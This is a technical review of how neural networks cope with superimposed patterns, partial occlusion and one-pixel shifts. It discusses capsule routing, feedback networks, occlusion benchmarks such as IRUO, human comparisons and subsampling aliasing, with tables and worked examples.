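Studies of superimposed patterns differ in whether the network was trained on overlaps. For a network trained on overlapping pairs, new pairs of the same kind are in distribution, whereas for one trained only on single patterns, every overlap is out of distribution. Bowers and colleagues' network is of the first kind, because it was trained on several words at once.

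Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani (2022), in *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, deliberately avoided such practice. Their conference poster, *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, describes small networks with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 20 outputs, all either on or off in the training patterns. The networks learned to produce a particular output pattern for each input pattern. The researchers then switched on the units for two learned input patterns together and checked whether the network produced both corresponding output patterns. Across three experiments, they varied how many units were on in each pattern.

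No network produced the complete combined output in any of the 75 trials. Average accuracy was 36% according to the poster and 38% according to the abstract, which defines accuracy as the share of the required units that the network switched on. This measure is lenient because a network that switched on every output would score 100%.

In one experiment, the output patterns were the same as the input patterns, so a network that copied its input would have passed the test. The failure there wasn't due to a lack of capacity. Training found another solution that worked equally well for single patterns. Vanegdom and colleagues examined the weights of smaller networks and concluded that training gives every weight a role in every pattern, so two patterns activated together disturb each other. For example, a network could learn to treat input 2 as evidence against output 1. This does no harm in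 training, where inputs 1 and 2 never occur together, but it suppresses a correct answer in the test.

Vanegdom and colleagues write in their poster that this makes it "impossible" to activate several representations at once. That seems too strong for networks in general, because other networks have learned to do it when their training included combinations. Their experiments used 20 binary numbers rather than pictures, so the 36% doesn't estimate how an image classifier would score.

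### Feedback during recognition

A network can also succeed on combinations after training only on single patterns, if it is built to explain them away. Achler, Vural and Amir (2009), in *Counting Objects with Biologically Inspired Regulatory-Feedback Networks*, used a network that repeatedly adjusts its outputs while looking at one image. Each class i has an output y_i, which changes in every round according to

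y_i ← (y_i / N_i) · Σ_j (x_j / Y_j)

The sum runs over the N_i features that belong to class i. x_j is the amount of feature j in the image, and Y_j is the total output of all the classes that contain feature j. The ratio x_j / Y_j is below one when the current outputs imply more of feature j than the image contains, which pushes those outputs down, and above one when they imply less, which pushes them up.

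In the seven-pixel example, suppose the input is A + B and all three outputs start at 1. After the first round, the outputs are 0.67 for A and B and 0.53 for C. After the second, they are 0.71 and 0.47. They gradually approach 1, 1 and 0, the same answer as solving the equation directly. C's output falls toward 0 because C shares all of its pixels with other classes, while A and B each have one pixel that no other class uses.

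Achler, Vural and Amir gave their network one example of each of the 26 letters, drawn on a 5×5 pixel grid. Its features were the 512 possible black-and-white patterns in a 3×3 window, and it counted how often each occurred anywhere in the scene. Training only connected each letter to the features it contained. They then tested all 17,576 combinations of three letters and all 456,976 of four, including repeats. The network identified and counted the letters correctly every time. With two a's and one b, for instance, the output for "a" settled at 2 and the output for "b" at 1.

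The letters stood at least three pixels apart in the picture, so no window contained parts of two letters. The network had to separate the sum of the letters' feature counts. This tests superimposed features, but it leaves out a difficulty of overlapping strokes, which can create features neither letter has and destroy features of either letter.

Achler (2010), in *Evaluating the role of feedback regulation in recognition processing*, trained several recognition methods on 26 individual patterns, then tested them on mixtures of two to eight of those patterns. A method passed if its most active outputs matched the patterns in the mixture, and only the feedback network passed. The patent *Feedback Systems and Methods for Recognizing Patterns* lists the other methods as a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and reports 100% accuracy for the feedback network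 on mixtures of up to eight letters.

The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the feedback network assumes that the features of several letters add together, exactly as they do in these tests, and the competing methods do not. The experiments do show that a network can recognise combinations without seeing them in training, at least when the combinations follow a rule built into its design.

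Achler found that the feedback method took roughly tens of times longer than a simple linear network to recognise a pattern, although it learned hundreds of times faster. It also needed more rounds when the patterns were more alike.

### When are single patterns enough?

The algebra of the seven-pixel example suggests that training on single patterns should be enough if two conditions hold. The features of a combined image must be the sum of the features of its parts, and the patterns must be linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Only one combination of patterns can then produce each sum. It also helps if each class has a single fixed appearance, as Achler's letters did.

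Deep image classifiers break the addition rule in their first layer, even when the pixels add up exactly. Suppose a kernel gives 1 at some position for one pattern and −1 for the other. The layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so these become 1 and 0, which add up to 1. But for the combined image, the kernel gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the feature disappears. Max pooling causes further losses, because the weaker responses it discards may belong to the other pattern.

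Linear independence is also hard to achieve when patterns vary naturally. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at most 784 of the 60,000 training digits can be linearly independent. If every training digit can serve as a template, many combinations of templates will generally reproduce an overlapping pair exactly, and most of them are nonsensical mixtures of dozens of faint digits. A recogniser therefore needs a further restriction, such as a preference for combinations of few templates.

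Some ambiguity remains even then. Achler, Vural and Amir consider three classes, where A has one feature, B has another and C has both. An image with both features could show A and B together or C alone, and their network can settle anywhere between these two answers, depending on its starting values. They suggest adding features that distinguish the cases, for instance by using windows of different sizes.

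Yao, Regan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Decomposition and Classification Through a Generative Model*, extended this approach to parts whose appearance varies. Their model has a separate image generator D_i for each part and represents a picture as

x ≈ Σ_i y_i · D_i(z_i)

where y_i indicates whether part i is present and z_i describes how it looks. To classify a picture, the model searches for the values of y and z that reproduce it most closely, with a penalty for using many parts.

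The model was trained on 64×64 images of three traffic signs, "left turn", "right turn" and "no right turn", and tested on "no left turn". It recognised 95% of the new signs. An ordinary convolutional network classified 99% of them as "left turn", apparently because it had learned to associate the left arrow with that category and the slash did not change the output.

The comparison isn't quite fair if the convolutional network had to choose among whole signs, because no training image was labeled "no left turn". The generative model had labeled examples of every part (the circle, the slash and each arrow). Some of the difference may come from the labels rather than the method of recognition.

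To learn a part that it can reuse in new combinations, a model also needs training images in which that part varies separately from the rest. In the training signs, the slash appeared only with the right arrow, but the right arrow also appeared without it, so the model could learn which pixels belonged to the slash. The circle appeared on every sign, and the model drew it as part of each arrow and left the circle's generator blank.

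### Overlapping digits in training and test

The standard benchmark for superimposed patterns, MultiMNIST, includes overlaps in its training set. To create it, Sabour and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by up to four pixels in each direction, placed each on top of another from a different class, and capped pixel values at the maximum. The resulting images are 36 by 36 pixels. The two digits' bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average, but the strokes overlap less because much of each box is empty. The dataset has 60 million training pairs and 10 million test pairs, made from separate sets of handwritten digits.

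Training gives the network both digits' labels, so it can learn what overlapping pairs look like. A good score is evidence that a network can separate digits after extensive training on overlaps, but not that it could do so after training only on images of single digits.

Sabour and colleagues used MultiMNIST to test their capsule network. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. Each of the ten digits has its own capsule, and the length of that capsule's vector, always below 1, represents the probability that the digit is present. The vector's direction represents details such as the digit's width, slant and stroke thickness. Unlike softmax outputs, the ten lengths do not have to sum to 1, so the network can give two digits a high probability at once.

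Training penalizes the network when the capsule for a digit that is present has a length below 0.9, and penalizes it less when the capsule for an absent digit has a length above 0.1. The network's decoder learns to redraw each digit separately, using that digit's capsule.

Two convolutional layers process the image before it reaches the digit capsules. For a MultiMNIST image, they produce a grid of 10 by 10 positions with 32 small capsules at each, or 3,200 in total. Each small capsule is meant to represent part of a digit. The network then has to decide which parts belong to which digit, through a procedure called routing by agreement:

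1. Each small capsule i multiplies its vector u_i by a learned matrix W_ij to predict the vector of digit capsule j. The prediction is û_ij = W_ij u_i.
2. The small capsule divides its influence among the ten digits, using coefficients c_ij that sum to one. These come from a softmax over scores b_ij. All the scores start at zero, so each digit initially receives a tenth.
3. Each digit capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these coefficients, so that s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij.
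4. The network shrinks the result to a length below one, using v_j = (|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)) · (s_j / |s_j|).
5. The score b_ij increases by the scalar product of v_j and û_ij, which is large when the prediction agrees with the result. The network then returns to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues use three rounds. For example, suppose there are only three small capsules, two digits and vectors with two components. All three small capsules predict (2, 0) for the first digit, but they disagree on the second, predicting (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). In the first round, each small capsule divides its influence equally between the digits, and the two digit capsules have lengths of 0.90 and 0.50. In the second round, the coefficients for the first digit rise from 0.50 to 0.86, 0.86 and 0.69, and the lengths become 0.96 and 0.28.

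This resembles explaining away, because a small capsule that sends more of its output to one digit must send less to the others. In one of Sabour and colleagues' examples, an 8 overlaps a 1, and the loop of the 8 doesn't activate the capsule for 0. However, the network has only one capsule per digit class, so it cannot represent two 3s in the same image, and MultiMNIST contains no pairs of the same digit.

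### Does routing explain the capsule network's accuracy?

The capsule network misclassified at least one digit in 5.2% of MultiMNIST images. The convolutional baseline did so in 8.1%, although it had about twice as many parameters. With only one round of routing, in which every small capsule divides its output equally, the capsule network's error was 7.5%. On these figures, routing accounts for 2.3 of the 2.9 percentage points between the two networks, which looked like strong evidence that routing caused the improvement.

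The two networks also differed in their training data and loss functions. Training the capsule network's decoder required a separate picture of each digit in every pair, information that the baseline never received.

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* examines these differences by removing or replacing one component of the capsule network at a time. The following results are for networks trained on 6 million overlapping pairs.

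| Version of the capsule network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.03% | 93.26% |
| No routing | 90.28% | 90.07% |
| Small capsules share their matrices | 86.92% | 86.44% |
| No shrinking of vectors (step 4) | 87.71% | 87.24% |
| No decoder | 90.28% | 90.17% |
| Standard loss function | 91.64% | 91.19% |

Routing helps, since removing it lowers accuracy by about 3 points, but removing the decoder lowers it just as much, and sharing the matrices lowers it more than twice as much. The decoder works almost as well (93.19%) when it redraws the image from all the digit capsules together, so redrawing the digits one at a time isn't essential.

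In every version, training accuracy is within one percentage point of test accuracy, so the weaker versions do worse even on the pairs they trained on. This supports the paper's explanation that routing and separate matrices help mainly by increasing the network's modelling capacity, its ability to fit complicated relationships between images and labels.

The strongest evidence against the original claim is that a plain convolutional network with large kernels and fully connected final layers reached 97.11% accuracy, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. The plain network had no capsules or routing and a similar number of parameters. It was also more accurate at every training-set size tested.

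Routing is therefore useful inside a capsule network but not necessary for recognising overlapping digits. The capsule network's advantage in the original experiment came at least partly from a weak baseline. The paper attributes this weakness to the baseline's smaller kernels, but that may not be the whole reason. The MultiMNIST baseline that Sabour and colleagues describe had large 9×9 kernels in its first layer. It also had pooling after each convolutional layer, which discards information about position and may have hurt accuracy as much as the smaller kernels in the second layer did.

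Another convolutional network, which averages each feature map over the whole image before classifying, did much worse than the capsule network on overlapping digits. Averaging mixes features from both digits and removes their positions. The same operation helps with shifted and rotated digits, so it improves one kind of robustness while weakening another.

These results don't establish whether the plain network explains patterns away internally. It may have learned weights that have an equivalent effect, like the fixed weights in the seven-pixel example, or it may have learned the typical appearance of each of the 45 possible pairs. Testing it on pairs of classes it had never seen together would help distinguish these possibilities.

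### Looking more than once

A network could also handle two overlapping objects by attending to them one at a time. In *Recurrent Attention Models with Object-centric Capsule Representation for Multi-object Recognition*, Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky (2021) combined capsules with a movable window. At each step the network samples an 18×18 view of the image, which can cover a small area in detail or a large one coarsely. It passes only the most active digit capsule to its decoder, which redraws part of the image and chooses the next view. The network adds up the digit scores over all steps to reach its answer.

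Adeli and colleagues' model had an error of 5.08% on MultiMNIST with ten views and 7.24% with three. The ten-view result is effectively equal to the capsule network's 5.2%, since the difference is smaller than the reported spread of 0.17 points over five runs. But their model had a third as many parameters, and it was trained on 3 million pairs instead of 60 million, without separate pictures of the two digits.

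They also removed parts of the three-view version, which had an error of 7.24%. The error rose to 7.77% with only one round of routing and to 8.04% without capsules. Repeated and selective viewing mattered more than routing in this network. The error rose to 8.98% when the network was given the whole image at each of the three steps, and to 10.63% when it processed the whole image only once.

This does not mean repeated viewing is necessary, because the plain network with large kernels processes each image once and still had a lower error than Adeli and colleagues' best version. Their single-pass version had a much smaller convolutional part, so its 10.63% error is a poor guide to what larger single-pass networks can do. Repeated viewing seems to help here by letting a small network reach good accuracy with less training data.

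Yao and colleagues also tested their generative model on MultiMNIST, where it reached only 65.6% accuracy after training on 128,000 images. They note that many of its errors were on pairs that people would also find hard to separate. But other networks scored much higher on the same kind of image, so the model probably often missed information that was available. Because the method searches for an explanation of the image, its reliability depends on the generators and the search procedure.

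### Marking features that belong together

To recognise two objects, the network must also keep track of which features belong to which object, a difficulty known as the binding problem. In the example of the circle and the bar, the network detected every feature but lost the information about which ones went together. One hypothesis about the brain is that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony, while those responding to different objects fire at different times.

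Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues (2025), in *GASPnet*, built a version of this idea into a small convolutional network. In addition to its usual activity, each position in a layer has a phase, an angle φ that works like the hand of a clock. When a signal passes from one position to another in the next layer, the network multiplies it by

1 + α · cos(φ_next − φ_previous)

With α = 0.8, the network multiplies signals between positions with the same phase by 1.8, and signals between positions with opposite phases by 0.2. Over six time steps, the phases of positions with matching features move closer together. In training, the network also receives a mask that shows which pixels belong to which object, and a penalty pushes different objects toward different phases.

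One of the datasets used to test GASPnet is a version of MultiMNIST in which the two digits do not overlap. GASPnet and an ordinary network of equal size were both close to 100% accurate on clean images from this dataset, but GASPnet did better than the ordinary network when the images were noisy.

The more relevant test used CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a transparent digit or item of clothing. The networks had to name both the overlaid item and the object in the photograph, using a separate set of outputs for each. GASPnet was slightly more accurate, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the photograph when the overlay was a digit, and only for the clothing when the overlay was clothing.

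GASPnet had a clearer advantage when the overlaid items were smaller than in training. Both networks trained on items 28 pixels wide, and Alamia and colleagues tested them on items as small as 14 pixels. GASPnet recognised the smaller items significantly better, while the two networks' accuracy on the photographs remained similar.

These gains are harder to interpret because GASPnet received masks and the ordinary network did not, so GASPnet had more information about the training images. For the overlaid photographs, the researchers also used separate validation images to select the best of five trained versions of GASPnet, then compared it with ten unselected versions of the ordinary network. This selection could account for some of the small differences. Both networks had also trained on overlaid images, so the experiment tests how well they handle new sizes of overlay, not whether they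 could recognise two superimposed objects after learning each one separately.

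## How well are partly covered objects recognised?

When two patterns are superimposed, both remain partly visible, but when one object covers another, the image contains nothing of the covered part and no network can recover it. If that part held the only difference between two classes, such as the badge that distinguishes two models of car, even the best possible classifier would have to guess.

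The occluder also has edges, colours and textures of its own, which may count as evidence for some other class. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) tested a classifier of 196 car types on photographs, covering the same areas with different materials. Plain grey patches lowered its accuracy, but cut-outs of foliage and rubble lowered it considerably more. Since the grey patches hid just as much of the car, the additional loss must come from the occluder's own visible features.

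### How the occluder wins the vote

Pooling evidence over the whole image exposes a network to both effects. The BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) describe in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, is the clearest case. It scores small patches of the picture separately for every class, then averages the scores:

z_k = (1/N) Σ_p e_k(p)

Here e_k(p) is the evidence for class k in patch p, and N is the number of patches. Suppose six of ten patches show a cat, and each gives 5 points to "cat" and 2 to "dog". The averages are 3.0 and 1.2. If grey card hides three of the cat patches and gives no points to any class, the averages fall to 1.5 and 0.6. "Cat" still wins, but its lead is halved. If striped cloth hides the same three patches and each gives 6 points to "zebra", then "zebra" averages 1.8 and wins, although half the cat is still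 visible.

Taking the maximum instead of the average would keep the cat's score at 5, but a single patch of cloth would then be enough for "zebra" to win with 6.

Most networks are less extreme than this, but some come close. Brendel and Bethge found that in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, parts of the picture more than about 30 pixels apart hardly affected each other's contribution. Deeper networks combined distant parts more. A transformer can give an occluder almost no weight, because its self-attention weights depend on the picture. But in Gijzen and colleagues' tests, foliage and rubble often drew the transformer's attention away from the car.

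Even a plain black patch can push a classifier towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's answers shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture covered, its answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. A ResNet-50 retrained on pictures with half the squares missing changed its answers much less often, so the visible squares still contained usable information.

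This helps to explain a result in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which divided each ImageNet picture into 196 squares and blacked out a random half. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is what random guessing achieves with 1,000 classes, while a transformer of similar size still scored 70%. *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* (Coggan and Tong, 2024) gives ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures as roughly 75%.

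This result can't be taken as the general effect of covering half an object, because the black squares formed a misleading pattern and lined up exactly with the transformer's patches, leaving every patch either intact or entirely black. The result also doesn't apply to all convolutional networks. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) covered about a quarter of each object with horizontal lines and found that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was about as robust as transformers, while ResNet-type networks did far worse.

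### Real objects behind real occluders

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) contains the largest comparison on natural occlusion. It introduces the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) dataset, which has about 88,000 images of 23 classes, cropped from video. The images have three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden.

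Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models only on unoccluded crops. The models' accuracies on the full test set were as follows.

| Model | Type | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% |
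| ViT-B | Transformer | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% |
| CompositionalNet | Part-based | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% |

DeiT and Swin beat the convolutional networks by a large margin, as Kassaw and colleagues conclude transformers typically do, but the plain ViT does slightly worse than ResNeXt. Every model loses between 29 and 35 percentage points from the first column to the last, so the models rank almost the same under heavy occlusion as they do without any. The better models seem to be better at recognising objects in general, with no special resistance to occlusion.

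Twenty people then classified a subset of 552 images, with eight images per class at each level. Each person labelled 200 of them by answering increasingly specific questions. A cross marked the centre of the crop, where the target usually was. Kassaw and colleagues excluded two people who consistently did worse than others on the same images.

| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
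|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

The best model is within three percentage points of people at every level of occlusion, while ResNet-50 is about 21 points behind people under heavy occlusion. With 184 images per level, the 2.8-point gap between people and Swin amounts to about five images, too few to establish that people are better.

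Swin with Mixup loses about 17 points between the first and last columns on this subset, but about 30 on the full test set. The subset leaves out small and blurred crops and represents all classes equally. Each level contains different pictures, not the same object with more of it hidden, so some of the loss on the full set probably comes from differences in size, blur or the mix of classes.

### Fences, leaves and snow

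The shape of the occluder matters as well as its area. Kassaw and colleagues drew grey boxes, grids and slanting lines over unoccluded crops and asked new volunteers to label some of the resulting images. Swin did almost as well as people when a solid box hid 70 to 90% of the object. The gap between Swin and people was about nine points larger when grids or lines hid the same share.

Another test covered parts of the images with regularly spaced squares from 1 to 16 pixels wide. Swin did clearly worse than people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or smaller, but almost as well when they were 16 pixels wide. This is likely because Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide. When large squares cover half the picture, many patches remain completely uncovered and the network can attend to those, whereas single-pixel squares covering half the picture leave every patch half grey.

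Kassaw and colleagues describe this as the problem of seeing an object through a fence or leaves, but their evidence comes from drawn patterns and only five people per experiment. Real leaves would also add texture, which might make recognition harder.

Models trained on web images have the same weakness. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions. One large version was 81.0% accurate on uncovered pictures. When the same shade of grey covered about 80% of the picture, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points if the grey formed six vertical bars and by 60.2 points if it formed thin streaks imitating rain.

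They measure robustness as average accuracy over all levels of coverage, divided by clean accuracy. Retraining the last layer of another CLIP model lowered this ratio for artificial snow from 54% to 36%. The ratio fell because clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while average accuracy in snow rose only from 30.0% to 31.7%.

### Can artificial occluders replace real ones?

Artificial occluders are easy to produce and allow exact control of the covered area. To test whether they produce the same model rankings as real occluders, Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 versions of their models under real occlusion and under five artificial kinds: white, black, noisy and zebra-print boxes, and objects cut from other photographs. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the rankings were random (p < 0.00000001 at both levels), and the researchers conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable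 substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

Ruling out random rankings is only weak evidence of agreement, but the same test statistic can be converted into Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). W is 0.91 for light occlusion and 0.84 for heavy occlusion, which strongly supports their conclusion. The main exception is ViT-B, which came eighth under light real occlusion and last under all five artificial kinds.

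The accuracies themselves do not carry over. These are for objects more than half hidden.

| Model | Real | Black boxes | Zebra print | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.1% | 48.0% |
| CompositionalNet | 32.1% | 46.4% | 24.9% | 43.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| DeiT-B | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
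| Swin-B | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |

Swin looks much more robust with black boxes than with real occluders. In the zebra-print column, ResNeXt and DeiT lose more than half the accuracy they had with black boxes. "Zebra" is one of the 23 classes, so these boxes may have supplied strong evidence for a wrong answer, as the striped cloth did in the example above.

### Recognising objects by their parts

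As a remedy, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposes CompositionalNet, a network that determines whether each position shows the object or something in front of it. It takes the feature map of an ordinary convolutional network and compares the features at each position with a learned dictionary of patterns, many of which resemble parts such as wheels. For each class and viewpoint, it learns which patterns are likely at each position. A separate occluder model, learned from pictures without any of the target objects, describes features that could appear anywhere.

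At every position the two models compete, and the better explanation counts. Suppose the features at three positions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.01 under "car", because a bush hides the third, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 under "bus". Multiplying gives 0.0056 for "car" and 0.012 for "bus", so the bush alone decides the matter. If the occluder model gives 0.2 at each position and replaces any lower value, "car" rises to 0.112 and "bus" stays at 0.012. (The full model also includes a prior probability of occlusion.)

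Kortylewski and colleagues reported that CompositionalNet clearly outperformed standard networks at recognising partly hidden vehicles, even when none of the training images showed partly hidden objects. A follow-up with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reported gains whether the underlying network was VGG-16, ResNet-50 or ResNeXt.

In the IRUO comparison, however, CompositionalNet was the least accurate model at every level of real occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that this is because IRUO's scenes and classes are more varied. The mechanism does seem to help a little with artificial occluders. From unoccluded objects to heavy black boxes, CompositionalNet loses 20 points of accuracy and VGG-16 loses 24, but under heavy real occlusion they lose 35 and 33. Even with black boxes, the smaller loss doesn't make up for CompositionalNet's lower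 accuracy on unoccluded objects. Many of IRUO's classes are animals, whose parts move more than a car's, which may make a model of expected positions less useful.

### Cut-and-paste training

Another remedy is to train on pictures in which only part of each object is visible. CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and sets the target probabilities by area, so a picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat is labelled 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. Because the rectangle may cover the dog's head, the network has to learn to recognise dogs from their legs and bellies too. Mixup, an older method, blends two whole pictures and their labels, so it doesn't completely hide any part of either object.

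Neither method helped much with real occlusion on IRUO. For objects more than half hidden, CutMix lowered ResNeXt's accuracy from 49.6% to 48.0% and Swin's from 59.4% to 58.1%. Mixup lowered ResNeXt's accuracy to 49.0% and raised Swin's to 59.7%. These figures may understate the methods' value, because the original training of modern transformers, before any fine-tuning, commonly includes both.

CutMix did help against some artificial occluders. It raised ResNeXt's accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4% with zebra-print boxes, which look more like the rectangles pasted into its training images. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, found a similar pattern when they trained models on images with many small squares pasted from other photographs instead of one rectangle. This training made ConvNeXt as good as an ordinary Swin at ignoring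 pasted squares. But on photographs of household objects behind wooden blocks or cardboard, a small ConvNeXt had the correct class among its top five guesses only slightly more often, 42.6% of the time instead of 40.4%. Swin gained little from the training in either test.

Gijzen and colleagues instead find the occluder and paint it grey when the model is in use. Their method compares the picture with clean reference images, treats whatever looks out of place as an occluder, and chooses a classifier trained for that amount of grey. This raised average accuracy over all levels of coverage by 18.5 points compared with a model trained on foliage-covered cars. However, the occluder becomes harder to find as it fills more of the picture.

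### How good is human accuracy as a ceiling?

A fall in accuracy under occlusion is a fault in the model only if the remaining pixels were enough to identify the object. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible classifier would be, so Kassaw and colleagues use human accuracy as an estimate. A model can exceed human accuracy, which is only a lower bound on what is achievable, like the retrained network's score on LAION-C's stickered pictures.

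In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) compared 27 people with 24 models on photographs partly hidden by circular masks. Several models recognised the hidden objects more accurately than people did, most clearly those trained on images paired with text. Tousi and colleagues attribute this to the text, but a model trained on more than 100 million images without text also beat people, so the amount of data may explain part of the advantage. Models trained on fewer images did much worse and often answered "clock" or "bottle", objects whose shapes resemble the masks.

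The people in that experiment saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which probably lowered their accuracy. An earlier study may instead have overstated human accuracy. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, gave people unlimited time to name vehicles hidden behind pasted objects, and reported 93.3% accuracy for people against 62.6% for the best convolutional network. But people typed their answers freely, and Zhu and colleagues excluded 5,359 answers that did not fit exactly one of the five vehicle classes, whereas the networks had to choose one of the five. Counting all the excluded answers as wrong would reduce human accuracy to about 73%, so the true gap could be between 10 and 31 points.

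People may also know the classes less well than a network trained on them. Kassaw and colleagues checked this by merging similar classes, such as "parrot" and "poultry" into "bird", but the gap between people and Swin hardly changed.

Coggan and Tong also tested whether people and models find the same pictures hard. They showed 30 people objects behind nine types of occluder and trained copies of one convolutional network on different kinds of covered pictures. Training with artificial shapes raised the network's accuracy, but only training with natural objects as occluders made its pattern of accuracy across the occluder types significantly more like that of people. The most human-like network accounted for only half of the variation in human accuracy that a model could explain. In a companion study, *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like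 recognition* (Coggan and Tong, 2024), both kinds of training increased agreement with people on individual images.

A model can also name a partly hidden object without working out what is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 multimodal models on whether an object was partly covered, how much of it was covered, and what the whole object looked like. The best of these mid-2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2%, compared with 89.6% for three volunteers and 35% for random guessing.

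## Why can a one-pixel shift change the label?

Azulay and Weiss found that moving a photograph by a single pixel can be enough to change the label a modern convolutional network gives it, even though the network applies the same weights at every position. In the 1980s, Kunihiko Fukushima argued that applying the same weights everywhere should let the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks, recognise an object equally well wherever it appears. He also showed that the neocognitron's output stayed the same when he moved, resized or slightly deformed the characters in its input, a property that Azulay and Weiss found later networks lack.

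### How often does the label change?

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks, three from the Keras software package and three from PyTorch, on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made one-pixel changes in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black canvas, and moved it by one pixel.
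- They did the same on a canvas filled in with colours from the photograph's edges.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel.

The top label changed in up to about 30% of cases, but much less often with ordinary cropping.

| Network | Cropping square moved | Small photograph moved on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
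| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic design, but one changes its label under cropping more than twice as often as the other. Details of the training or the software evidently also affect how often the label changes.

The 30% figure may reflect the strangeness of the pictures more than the shift, because these networks trained on crops and had rarely if ever seen a small photograph on a black canvas. Azulay and Weiss answer this objection by noting that a fully invariant classifier gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, however strange, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to its training images. If the strangeness of the pictures explains the failures, the networks are only partially invariant, which is what Azulay and Weiss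 conclude. For someone who uses a classifier on ordinary photographs, though, the cropping figures of 5% to 14% are more relevant.

### What goes wrong when a network skips positions

Many convolutional networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions. If every layer has a stride of one, shifting the image only shifts each map, so the map's average stays the same except for effects at the borders. This is no longer guaranteed when a layer subsamples, meaning that it keeps only some of the positions.

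Suppose a feature detector responds at one place and produces the map 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A layer with stride two keeps the first, third and fifth values, which are 0, 1 and 0. If the picture moves one step to the right, the map becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the layer keeps only zeros. The feature is still in the picture, but later layers no longer receive the detector's response to it.

Blurring the map before subsampling fixes this. The filter (1, 2, 1)/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

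| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blurred map | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Values kept | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum is now the same because the filter gives half of every response to the odd positions and half to the even ones.

Azulay and Weiss state the general condition using an idea from a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues. A feature map r is shiftable if its value at any position x can be recovered from the values at the positions x_i that the layer keeps:

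r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) · r(x_i)

Here B is a fixed interpolation function. If we add up both sides over all positions x, we get

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) · Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K · Σ_i r(x_i)

where K is the sum of B over all positions and is the same for every i. Shifting the picture doesn't change the sum on the left, so it can't change the sum over the kept positions either. Pooling over a shiftable map therefore gives an invariant result.

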